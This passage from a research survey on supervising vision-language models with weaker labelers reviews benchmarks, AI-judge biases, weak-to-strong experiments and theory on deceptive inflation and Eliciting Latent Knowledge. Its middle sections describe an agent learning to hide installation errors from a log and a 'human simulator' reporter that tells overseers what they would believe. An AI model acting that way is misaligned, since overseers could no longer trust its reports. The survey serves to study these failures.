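A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model sees well. Asadi and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra, but its large lead over people on medical questions could come partly from clues in the wording. A model can also reach the right answer despite misreading the image. In *Do You See Me* (2025), human annotators found perception errors in 29.0% of the responses where Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the right answer.

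To get a fairer test, Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed 77% of MicroVQA, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell to 15.4% on the rest. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, since it is below the rate for random guessing and the filter tends to keep questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. They don't claim that models never use images.

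### Looking for the difference inside the model

When the image is present, a model's answer doesn't show whether the image influenced it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of that influence in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the input.

The researchers asked each question twice, once with the image and once without. If the two responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labeled the response with the image "mirage-like", meaning the model may have ignored the image. If the model said it couldn't answer when it had no image, they labeled the response with the image "non-mirage-like". They left out cases that fit neither description.

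Differences in topic or wording could make these two groups easy to tell apart, so the researchers also had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times. When one phrasing produced a mirage-like response and another did not, they paired the two responses, which concerned the same image and almost the same question. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations to tell the two kinds of response apart.

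For Qwen3-VL-32B, the classifier was right 61.2% of the time across three benchmarks, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the text of the responses was right 52.2% of the time. For the smaller Ovis2.5-2B, the figures were 72.2% and 64.9%. The activations therefore seem to carry some information about whether the model used the image, but not much.

The classifier did much better when it received the change in activations that the image caused:

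$$\Delta h = h^{\mathrm{img}} - h^{\varnothing}$$

Here *h*^img denotes the activations with the image and *h*^∅ those without it. Accuracy rose to 77.4% for Qwen and 91.8% for Ovis. This is less impressive than it looks, because the labels came from comparing the same two runs. A model that says it can't see an image will have quite different activations from one that describes a fracture, and the classifier can use this difference.

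The labels are also uncertain. A model that expects a normal chest X-ray might look at the image, find that it is normal, and give the same answer it gave without the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and their evidence correlational. They hypothesize that some mirages come from guessing from the text and others from constructing a false image internally.

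### Text that contradicts the image

A labeler always reads some text that makes a claim about the picture. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested how much such text can change what a model reports. They used 499 AI-generated pictures of odd scenes and 499 ordinary photographs. For each picture, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, along with true, false and irrelevant sentences. For the odd scenes, the false sentence described what one would normally expect.

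GPT-5.1 answered 26.3% of the questions about odd scenes correctly from the image alone. With the false sentence added, it answered 7.9% correctly and adopted the false claim in 92.0% of cases, even though its instructions were to prioritize the image.

The other five models did better with the false sentence than with no text. Qwen3-Instruct, for example, rose from 56.2% to 77.8%, perhaps because even a false sentence indicates what the question is about. The wording of the text mattered too. When GPT-4o wrote the false sentences for 100 of the odd scenes, GPT-5.1 got 68.0% right. The 7.9% is therefore best read as an example of how badly a capable model can fail, and is weak evidence of how often models fail in normal use.

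The same model, GPT-5.1, did far better when Lai and Huang had it describe the image before it saw the false sentence. A second call then received the description and the sentence and had to decide between them, which raised accuracy to 84.2%. Accuracy was only 63.7% when the first call also saw the sentence, so part of the gain came from withholding the sentence until the model had described the image. But this method made two of the six models less accurate in at least some conditions, so a developer would have to test it on the particular labeler.

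### Why shared errors matter more than random ones

None of this contradicts the success of RLAIF-V, because preference training can tolerate a lot of errors if they are random. Suppose that the two answers in a pair differ only in a claim of some type *k*, and that the labeler prefers the true answer with probability *p_k*. Among *N* such pairs, the number that favor the truth minus the number that favor the falsehood is on average

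$$N p_k - N(1-p_k) = N(2p_k-1)$$

If the labeler is right 70% of the time, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 40 in every 100 pairs. With more pairs, the random errors tend to cancel out. This is a simplification, since direct preference optimization doesn't weight all pairs equally, but it shows why a mediocre labeler can still be useful.

The sum is negative when *p_k* is below one half, and overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose two labelers are each right on 90% of all pairs. One makes its mistakes at random, so its labels favor the truth by a net 80 out of 100 on every type of claim, including clocks. The other misreads every clock but is right about everything else, and clocks make up 10% of the pairs. Its labels on clocks favor the wrong time by a net 100 out of 100, and collecting more data reinforces the error.

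If the student misreads clocks the same way the labeler does, training will usually leave the error uncorrected, as in the town-square example. If the student sometimes reads clocks correctly, training will discourage it from doing so. In both cases the student and the labeler end up agreeing, so comparing them will not expose the mistake.

There is good evidence that models share errors. Much larger models also misjudged the pairs in *VL-RewardBench* that four small models had gotten wrong. On the hallucination pairs, Qwen2-VL-72B preferred the worse answer 67.2% of the time. If these pairs were merely hard to judge, it should have been right about half the time, so its score suggests that it favored the same wrong answers as the small models.

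Repeated voting showed the same thing. When Li, Wei and colleagues asked each judge five times and took the majority answer, Qwen2-VL-72B was 1.7 points less accurate than when asked once. Voting removes random mistakes, but if a judge is usually wrong about a question, voting makes it wrong more often. GPT-4o, which was right more often than not, gained 2.4 points with seven votes.

Judges may also favor models related to themselves. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026), GPT-4o scored GPT-5's answers an average of 0.85 points higher than people did, while it scored open models accurately or strictly. A Gemini 3 judge was too generous to every model. Guo and colleagues detected no favoritism when three judges from different companies graded five models on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* using reference answers and detailed grading instructions. The Japanese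 study also supplied reference answers, so these don't always remove the bias, but an answer that people have already agreed on leaves less room for it.

### How far splitting answers into claims helps

A defender of RLAIF-V can reply that most of these tests used judges the wrong way. *VL-RewardBench*, *MM-JudgeBias* and the study by Park and colleagues had judges evaluate whole answers, but people agreed with RLAIF-V's labeler far more often when it judged single claims instead.

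Giving a labeler one short question is a good way to address the worry that fluent text sways judges, because the labeler never sees the argument around the claim. In the study by Park and colleagues, the judge could answer the plain question in more than half of the cases where it made an error, so asking only plain questions might prevent many of those errors. The text would still have some influence, because a question like "Does the clock read around 11:20?" suggests an answer.

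Splitting the description into single claims doesn't help when the labeler cannot see the detail in question, such as the time on a clock. If the labeler answers from what is typical of a living room, a shorter question won't necessarily make it look at the image. Most of the questions in *Mirage* were short and direct, and models still answered them without an image. The 96.7% agreement that Yu and colleagues reported for single claims is an average over pairs, many of which were probably about ordinary objects, so a labeler could reach that figure and still misread every clock.

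### What the tests need from people

Researchers count a judge's errors against known answers, and in these tests people supplied or checked most of those answers by looking at the images. Li, Wei and colleagues also discarded pairs with poor images and pairs that required more than graduate-level knowledge. That makes sense for a benchmark, but it removes the cases that most resemble supervising superhuman perception. If an AI judge disagreed with a person about a scan because it had seen something real that the person missed, such a benchmark would mark the judge wrong.

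Tests that remove or swap the image don't have this limitation. A supervisor can replace a scan and see whether the system's answer changes without knowing whether the scan shows cancer. Asadi and colleagues describe a system for reading heart images that makes such comparisons as it runs, and they report that it no longer answers when the image is missing. A supervisor could use the same check on a system that sees more than people do. It would catch a system that ignores the scan, but not one that responds to an irrelevant mark left by the scanner, because that answer does depend on the image.

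## Theory: what a supervisor who sees less can and cannot teach

An imperfect labeler can still improve a student, and a toy model with invented numbers shows when. Suppose that a labeler rejects each false claim with probability *t* and each true claim with probability *f*. Answer A makes ten true claims, and answer B makes nine true claims and one false one. As in RLAIF-V, the answer with fewer rejected claims wins the comparison. On average the labeler rejects 10*f* claims in A and 9*f* + *t* in B, so the difference is

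$$(9f + t) - 10f = t - f$$

If the labeler rejects 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones, B gets 0.75 more rejections than A on average. If the labeler cannot tell true claims from false ones, *t* equals *f* and the average difference is zero, however much data the developer gathers.

So far, the labeler has been equally likely to reject any true claim. Now suppose one of the ten true claims in A describes something the student can see but the labeler can't, and the labeler rejects this claim with probability 0.6. A student that states it averages 9 × 0.05 + 0.6 = 1.05 rejections, while a student that leaves it out averages 0.45. Training will therefore favor leaving the claim out, even though it is true. Scoring answers by the proportion of rejected claims doesn't help, since the proportions are 10.5% and 5%.

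A developer might try to discourage silence by adding a point for each accepted claim and subtracting one for each rejected claim. The table compares three things the student could say about the hidden detail, including a falsehood that the labeler rejects only 5% of the time because it sounds right.

| What the student says | Average rejections | Average score with the new rule | Score if the labeler could see |
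|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.60 | −0.2 | +1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A plausible falsehood | 0.05 | +0.9 | −1 |

Under the new rule silence no longer wins, but the plausible falsehood does, and that is the worst of the three.

The figure of 0.6 is invented but plausible. Radiologists in the pancreatic cancer study detected 39% of the cancers, so they would have rejected a true claim of cancer about 61% of the time. If a developer trained a student on such judgments, the student would learn to answer "no cancer" even when it detected cancer, because radiologists would approve that answer more often. If it could also tell which cancers radiologists catch, it would learn to report only those. The labels would still carry some information, because radiologists presumably report cancer more often when it is present. The developer might recover some of that information from the student's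 probabilities, but not from its yes-or-no answers.

### Feedback from a judge who sees part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed a more general form of this problem. In their setting, an AI agent carries out a task and sees everything relevant to it. A person compares two runs of the task but sees only part of each, such as a log file. From that part the person forms a belief about what happened and estimates how good the run was. The person tends to choose the run with the higher estimate, with some randomness. The training software treats these choices as if the person had seen everything, so it learns to reward the apparent value of a run:

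$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Here *s* is the run that really happened, *O*(*s*) is what the person sees of it, and *G* is the true value of a run. *B* is the probability the person gives to each possible run *s*′ after seeing *O*(*s*). Two runs that look the same to the person have the same apparent value, however different they really are.

A run's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value falls short of its true value, or zero if it doesn't. Lang and colleagues average each error over the runs an agent produces under a given policy, which is the rule it uses to choose actions. They then define two ways a policy can be worse than the truly best one.

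- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher overestimation error than the best policy and also looks better than it.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower underestimation error than the best policy but is truly worse.

Overjustification is less obviously a failure, because the person ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving to an advisor that last week's work got done and has no time left to plan the next steps.

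Their main theorem assumes that what the person sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness. Suppose that the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and that the truly best policy does not look best. Then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows quickly from the definitions. If *J* is the average true value of a policy and *J*<sub>obs</sub> its average apparent value, then

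$$J_{\mathrm{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$$

where the last two terms are the average overestimation and underestimation errors. The policy that looks best has a higher *J*<sub>obs</sub> than the truly best policy and a lower *J*. The difference between the two errors must therefore be larger, so either overestimation went up or underestimation went down. The first is deceptive inflation and the second is overjustification. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as a bound: errors of evaluation must favor the worse policy by at least as much as it loses in true value.

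Both failures appear in the toy model. The plausible falsehood is deceptive inflation. Silence counts as overjustification, because it keeps the labeler from underestimating a true claim but leaves that claim out of the answer.

### Hiding errors in a log file

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that installs software while a person reads the log. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1 point. The agent can stop there or try to install CUDA, a package for programming graphics processors. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the CUDA installation with a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the installation then fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after the driver. Suppose a hidden failure subtracts 1 point more than an open one.

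The best policy depends on how likely the installation is to succeed. The policy that looks best also depends on how strongly the person suspects a hidden failure after seeing a short log. Two combinations give these values:

| Policy | True value, 50% success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
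| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case the agent should install CUDA openly, but it learns to hide errors because hiding them looks better to the person. With these point values, hiding them scores higher whenever the person's suspicion is below 83%.

Making the person more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. In the second case, the installation will probably fail and the agent should stop after the driver. But a suspicious person suspects the agent of hiding something when the log is short, so the agent learns to attempt the installation and fail visibly, which is called overjustification. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long log that the person would rather not read. The agent learns to skip the installation if the person is 90% confident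 that a silent log means success, and to produce the long log if the person is only 10% confident. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on the choices of simulated people, the behavior changed almost exactly where the theory predicted.

### How far the theorem applies to images

A person reading a log lacks some of the data, whereas a labeler judging an image description has the same image as the student. The theory can still apply to the labeler. A follow-up paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), also covers judges who have all of the data but cannot tell what it implies, such as a person reading a proof that is too hard to check or a radiologist who looks at a scan and misses a sign of cancer.

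The analysis also covers direct preference optimization, which RLAIF-V used, because that method fits a reward to the same kind of choices. The proof doesn't require a human judge, so it should also hold for AI labelers whose choices follow the same pattern.

The theorem rests on idealizations. It assumes that the judge's choices follow estimated value apart from well-behaved noise, an assumption Lang and colleagues call unrealistic but optimistic. It also assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons and that training finds the policy with the highest apparent value. Real training runs stop well short of that. Finally, it assumes that the judge doesn't know how the agent behaves. A judge who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly would already have discounted any habit of hiding errors, so the average apparent and true values would be equal. The theorem therefore shows what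 strong training pushes towards, but not how often a real student reaches that point.

### Allowing for the judge's limits

One remedy for training software that misinterprets a judge's choices is to give it a correct account of what the judge believes. Lang and Forré describe an early experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand and approved when it seemed to grasp a ball, though sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball. If the software were told that the viewers believed the hand was holding the ball, it could attribute their approval to holding the ball rather than to hovering in front of it.

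Lang and colleagues worked out how much this remedy can achieve. Even if the software knows the judge's beliefs exactly and has unlimited comparisons, it can only narrow the true values down to a set of candidates of the form

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad \mathbf{B}G' = 0$$

where *c* is a constant, which makes no difference to the agent's choices. *G*′ is any change in values that averages out to zero under the judge's beliefs, whatever the judge observes. (It must also be one that could arise from giving values to individual states of the environment.) Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. The person's choices therefore reveal only an average of the two values. The software could wrongly conclude that success with the command is worth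 far more, and the agent would learn to hide errors after all. In the example with the long log there is no ambiguity, and the choices determine the values completely.

They compared the two approaches in four simulated cases where ordinary training failed. Training that allowed for the judge's beliefs found the best policy in three cases and failed in the fourth because of ambiguity. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, since the values were ambiguous there too. They also proved that small mistakes about the judge's beliefs cause only small mistakes about values, provided there is no ambiguity.

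Nobody could write down a real person's beliefs about every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. In their version, the ambiguity disappears if different observations prompt beliefs varied enough to span all combinations of features that can occur. They also show that a stand-in for the person's beliefs need not be exact, as long as it can represent everything a true account of them can, and they suggest building one from a large pretrained model. Their proposal is theoretical, and they report no experiments.

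Li, Liu and colleagues object that beliefs specified by hand don't carry over to open-ended tasks. They instead train a second model, the monitor, to read the full record of what an agent did and point out deception, while a fixed verifier checks the monitor's accusations. They report that this works even when the monitor is notably less capable than the agent. It is a good remedy when evaluators have looked only at the final result and the record contains what they missed. But the guarantee requires the verifier's error to stay below half the reward for a correct accusation. A verifier that couldn't tell true accusations from false ones would score both the same, so its error on at least one kind would be twice that limit or more.

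Superhuman perception poses a more basic obstacle. Even if the software correctly infers that radiologists want true reports about scans, it still has to determine whether a particular report is true before rewarding it. In the simulated examples, it could read the state of the simulated computer. But at the time of a scan, the information that a patient has an unseen cancer may exist only inside the system that detected it.

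### Two kinds of reporter

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get such information out of a model. In their main example, an AI system operates the defenses of a vault that holds a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera feed and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted video, and the system carries out actions whose videos look good. Some actions would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or put a screen in front of the camera, and the video would still look perfect. But the predictor must somehow represent the fake or the screen to predict that video correctly.

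The obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra output of the model that answers questions in words. The developer trains it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, hoping it will also answer harder questions honestly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator reports what the model's own information implies about the diamond. A human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video.

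Let *z*(*x*) be the direct translator's answer in case *x* and *h*(*x*) the human simulator's. On claims that are checkable by looking, *h*(*x*) is the true answer. If the model also gets these cases right, *z*(*x*) is the true answer too. The two reporters then give identical answers throughout the training data, and any score that depends only on answers must be the same for both:

$$z(x) = h(x) \text{ for every training case } x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathcal{L}(z) = \mathcal{L}(h)$$

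Neither collecting more cases of the same kind nor testing the finished model on new ones changes this. Labeling mistakes make the result worse. If people mislabel 200 of 10,000 cases, a perfect direct translator's answers will differ from the labels 200 times, while a perfect human simulator's will always match, so training favors the simulator.

The argument applies directly to AI feedback on images. A student might learn to state what a photograph shows, or it might learn to state what someone checking the photograph would accept. Either way it would do well on Object HalBench, whose answers come from people who looked at the pictures. A good score rules out some bad students, such as one that describes what living rooms usually contain rather than what is in the picture. But we cannot tell from the score which of the two the student learned, so we cannot tell what it would report about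 things its supervisor is unable to see.

There is also no obvious reason to expect a model to learn the direct translator by default. Vision-language models learn much of their language from text that people wrote, so predicting what a person would say about an image is close to what they learned first. Christiano and colleagues similarly suggest that as language models become more capable, it may get harder to tell whether they are using words to express what they have worked out or to predict what a person would say.

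The harm a human simulator does depends on how it is used. If it reads scans, it calls a scan normal whenever a radiologist would, and patients don't benefit from what only the model detected. In the vault, the system also searches for actions that lead to good reports. A human simulator would report that the diamond is safe whenever a deception would fool a person, so the search would favor deceptions that people cannot detect.

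### What the formal version proves

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct and honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. For a sufficiently capable model with enough information, the two coincide. But developers cannot give feedback that depends directly on facts they don't observe, and they can fail to observe a fact even when they have the data. In one example, a drone can work out the shapes of nearby objects from its laser readings, but the person who receives those readings cannot interpret them and so doesn't know the shapes.

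According to one theorem, if an evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern that a model can learn, then every model that performs optimally under all conditions will simulate the evaluator. Another theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. In that case, a training method with no preference among models that perform optimally in training may produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest model.

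The paper's title is stronger than these results. The second theorem shows only that methods that judge a model by its behavior cannot guarantee that it is honest. Honest models might still be the usual outcome, and a method that examines the inside of the model might favor them. The theorem also assumes that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it may really be.

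The first theorem is the more worrying for AI feedback on images because AI labelers make systematic mistakes, such as misreading clocks. A student trained to the limit on their judgments would reproduce those mistakes. Real students are far from that limit and sometimes outperform their labelers, so they don't copy every error. But the theorem suggests that training more thoroughly on the same labels could make a student less truthful about the details that labelers get wrong.

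### Proposed replies and their weaknesses

Christiano and colleagues test possible solutions by looking for any case, however unusual, in which a method would fail. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but many of these methods might still work in practice. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for even the worst case at perhaps 50%.

Some of the replies try to obtain better labels. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels the video using their knowledge of what they did. The equivalent for images would be to have a person hide a faint object in a picture, then train the model on that person's labels. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would then give wrong answers and score worse than the direct translator. But a reporter could also learn to simulate an ideal viewer who checks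 the picture for everything people know how to hide. This reporter would pass every such test and still fail to report signs that no one knows about.

Another reply is to improve what people know, with AI assistants that help them do science. For the scans, this might mean teaching radiologists to recognize the signs that the system uses. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are safe and honest, but object that training a network on data may discover useful patterns much faster than people can come to understand them, even with help. In their example, a more powerful version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far fewer resources to train than a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. A more speculative method would search directly for the changes to people's model of the world that most improve their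 predictions. But the best predictive model might have no part that corresponds to "diamond", in which case people couldn't use it to answer questions about diamonds.

Other proposals favor the direct translator because of how it works, since the two reporters give the same answers in training. A human simulator must contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to look up what the predictor has already worked out, so a developer could penalize complexity. This fails if the predictor is so large and strange that translating from it is more complicated than modeling a person. Penalizing computation time has a similar weakness, but Christiano and colleagues consider it more hopeful because the translator can reuse the predictor's work. They leave open whether a developer could construct the training questions this would need, on which simulating a person is slow and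 translating is quick.

A developer could also compare answers across similar cases. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera in two nearly identical ways, and people would notice only one of them. A human simulator would report tampering only in the case people would notice, and that inconsistency looks suspicious. With images, an experimenter could gradually fade a visible sign of disease. A direct translator should keep reporting the sign for as long as the model can detect it, whereas a human simulator should stop when people can no longer see it. The counterexample is a reporter that has learned to answer consistently without answering truthfully. Christiano and colleagues say their argument for this counterexample is far from watertight, so consistency checks remain one of the better options.

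Another approach is to look for the truth in the model's internal activations. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarizes studies in which signals in the activations predicted whether a statement was true even when the text was misleading. This is encouraging because it suggests that models often represent information they don't express. But to confirm that a signal tracks truth, researchers compare it with answers they know. If people could work out all of those answers by looking, a signal for "people would believe this" would pass the same test.

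Harris and colleagues instead propose telling the model during training how reliable its evaluator is, then telling it after training that an ideal evaluator will judge the answer. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward for agreeing with wrong answers varied, and a label in the prompt indicated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. With ordinary training, the model accepted 47.9% of wrong answers. With labels in training and a label for a strict evaluator afterwards, it accepted 21.6% on average, though the method failed in three of nine runs.

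The experiment is also easier than the problem it is meant to address. The labels covered a range of evaluators, and the stricter ones already gave a higher reward for rejecting a wrong sum than for accepting it, so the model only had to continue a trend it had seen in training. For an unseen cancer, every available evaluator would approve of "normal", and the developer would have no stricter examples to start the trend.

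## Weak-to-strong experiments in vision

Only experiments can show how many of a weaker labeler's systematic mistakes a student model copies in practice. The AI-feedback runs on images provide little evidence, because none used a labeler that clearly saw less well than its student. Researchers have paired a weaker labeler with a stronger student on an easier task, image classification.

### The design and the ImageNet result

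Burns and colleagues first train a small model on true labels and have it label new examples, mistakes included. They then train a large model on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on true labels to see how well it could have done. As a formula, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

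Here *a*<sub>weak</sub> is the accuracy of the weak supervisor, *a*<sub>student</sub> that of the large model trained on the supervisor's labels, and *a*<sub>ceiling</sub> that of the large model trained on true labels. A value of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a value of 1 means it did as well as the large model trained on true labels.

Burns and colleagues used language models in most of their experiments, but one used images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and it labeled photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. The students were two newer networks, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/8, which had learned from images without category labels, using a method called DINO. The researchers left these networks unchanged and trained only a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on each network's activations. They trained the probes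 on 40,000 images and tested them on 10,000 others.

| Student | AlexNet | Student with AlexNet's labels | Student with true labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The ViT-B/8 gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, or 41.5%. It was the better student in absolute terms, but it recovered a smaller share of the gap because it had more to gain. The measure is the share of a model's possible gain that training on the labels achieved, so a high figure can also mean that the possible gain was small.

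Results in the other settings, with ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels, varied a great deal:

| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps between supervisor and student |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

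By these figures, vision was about as easy as language and much easier than reward modeling. But there are only two vision results, both with the same supervisor. The vision students were also linear probes, which are less able to fit a complicated pattern of supervisor mistakes, whereas the main language experiments retrained the whole model. This difference may not matter much, since Burns and colleagues found similar trends when they used probes on language tasks, but the comparison is too loose to show that vision is easier.

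The reward-modeling result may be more relevant to AI feedback. In that task the model predicts which of two replies people prefer, and RLAIF-V also trains on comparisons between answers. The low figure doesn't carry over directly, because the replies came from ordinary chatbot conversations, with no images and no splitting into claims. Still, weak labels worked worst on this task, which resembles preference training more than the other tasks Burns and colleagues tried.

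### Letting the student disagree

A student that only imitates its supervisor has no reason to correct it. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the student's probabilities *f* match a target. The target is the supervisor's label *f<sub>w</sub>* in the first term and the student's own current choice, treated as certain, in the second. The weight α was at most 0.75. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

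Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, adapted the idea to image classifiers. They replaced the fixed α with a weight β that varies from image to image. If *p<sub>s</sub>* is the probability the student gives to its own first choice and *p<sub>w</sub>* the probability it gives to the supervisor's first choice, their formula simplifies to

$$\beta = \frac{p_w}{p_s + p_w}$$

The stated aim is to let the student rely on its own prediction when it is confident, but the printed formula seems to do the reverse. If the student gives 80% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", and the supervisor's label is "dog", β is 0.11, so 89% of the weight goes to the supervisor's label. If the supervisor's label is "cat" instead, β is 0.5, its maximum. This may be a misprint, and the accuracies below don't depend on how the formula is read.

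| Images | Supervisor | Student with supervisor's labels only | Student with true labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (MobileNet-V2 to ResNet-50) | 66.9% | 74.7% | 80.4% | 58% |
| CIFAR-100 (ShuffleNet-V1 to WRN-40-2) | 72.4% | 76.7% | 77.2% | 89% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50 to ViT-B) | 80.4% | 82.5% | 83.5% | 68% |
| iNaturalist, 8,142 species (student ViT-B) | 67.4% | 72.0% | 75.3% | 58% |

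The new weighting contributed little to these gains. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, it beat the fixed weighting by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Students that only imitated the supervisor's probabilities recovered 48% to 84% of the gap.

Guo and colleagues also claim that weak supervision can beat training on a complete set of true labels, but the runs behind that claim used both the true labels and the weak supervisor's labels. On ImageNet, the combination reached 83.9%, compared with 83.5% for true labels alone. Every student trained only on the supervisor's labels scored lower than the version trained on true labels.

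The shares recovered may also be somewhat inflated. In knowledge distillation, which this work builds on, the supervisor usually labels the same images it learned from. If that happened here, its labels would have been more accurate than its test scores, and the students would have had better supervision than the table shows. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem in their language experiments by having the weak model label examples it had not trained on.

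### Starting from what CLIP already knows

CLIP is a model that learned to match images with captions. Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, used it as the student, with ordinary image classifiers as supervisors. Their images came from DomainNet, which shows the same 345 categories of object in six styles, from photographs to infographics and quick drawings. The supervisors labeled images held out from their own training. These are the averages over the six styles:

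| Method | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 58.5% | – |
| Linear probe on the supervisor's first choices | 57.7% | −10% |
| Linear probe on the supervisor's full probabilities | 61.1% | 32% |
| Class prototypes | 64.7% | 78% |
| Training on true labels | 66.5% | 100% |

The plain linear probe did worse than its supervisor in five of the six styles. Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning overfits to the supervisor, but they don't report how often the probe repeated the supervisor's mistakes, and it could score about as well while making different ones. The result also depends on the supervisor. When they tried five other supervisors on the clip-art images, the same probe beat four of them by 5 to 11 points and tied with the fifth.

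Their own method gives each category a prototype, a list of numbers that CLIP compares with the numbers for an image. Each prototype starts as CLIP's encoding of a phrase such as "a photo of a bicycle", so the student begins with what CLIP learned about bicycles from captions. Training then only has to refine the prototype to fit the supervisor's probabilities. The method was 3.67 percentage points more accurate than the next best one.

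The test with five supervisors supports this account. The supervisors' accuracy ranged from 51% to 69%, but the prototype students all scored between 71.8% and 72.5%. If the supervisors had been teaching the categories, a much better supervisor should have produced a noticeably better student. The main results don't include CLIP with its starting prototypes and no training, and without that comparison one can't tell how much the supervisors contributed.

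Results on the quick drawings support the same conclusion. CLIP recognizes these drawings poorly without further training, and the prototypes lost their advantage on them, scoring 48.0% against 48.2% for a linear probe trained on the supervisor's probabilities. Both students still did slightly better than the supervisor, which scored 46.7%.

### When the truth is what people think

In all of these tests, an image has a correct category. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning*, applied the design to judging how good a video looks to people, where the right answer is an opinion. The supervisors were five existing video quality models, all trained on one large set of human ratings. The student, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters called LLaVA-OneVision, learned from the scores that a supervisor gave to social media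 videos.

The models were scored by rank correlation with human ratings, which is 1 if a model puts the videos in exactly the order that people do. On videos like those the supervisors had trained on, students and supervisors did about equally well, at 0.82 to 0.85. On unfamiliar kinds, such as gaming footage and video with very high frame rates, the supervisors scored between 0.49 and 0.57, and their students, trained on 200,000 videos, scored between 0.54 and 0.59. A version of the student trained on human ratings scored 0.577 on the unfamiliar videos, and two of the five students trained on machine labels beat it. The comparison isn't clean, because the students with machine labels also learned from different videos.

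Since the advantage appeared only on unfamiliar material, it probably came from the student's broader pretraining. Burns and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretraining on large and varied data made models more robust to changes in the data. A supervisor that learned from one set of videos may rely on features that predict ratings only in that set, and a more broadly pretrained student can be less dependent on them.

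Cao and colleagues then averaged the five supervisors, which raised the correlation on unfamiliar videos from 0.591 to 0.602. Adding pairs of videos that they had damaged themselves, for instance by blurring one more than the other, raised it to 0.650. The confidence term and a second round of training on harder pairs brought it to 0.722.

The labels on the damaged pairs are correct by construction, because whoever blurred the video knows which version is worse. Unlike the supervisors' scores, they don't depend on a weak model's judgment. All five supervisors had learned from human ratings, so human perception was both the source of the supervision and the standard of success, although Cao and colleagues describe their result as needing no human labels. If a student detected a flaw that no viewer can see and lowered the video's score for it, these tests would count that as an error.

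### Why a student can beat its supervisor

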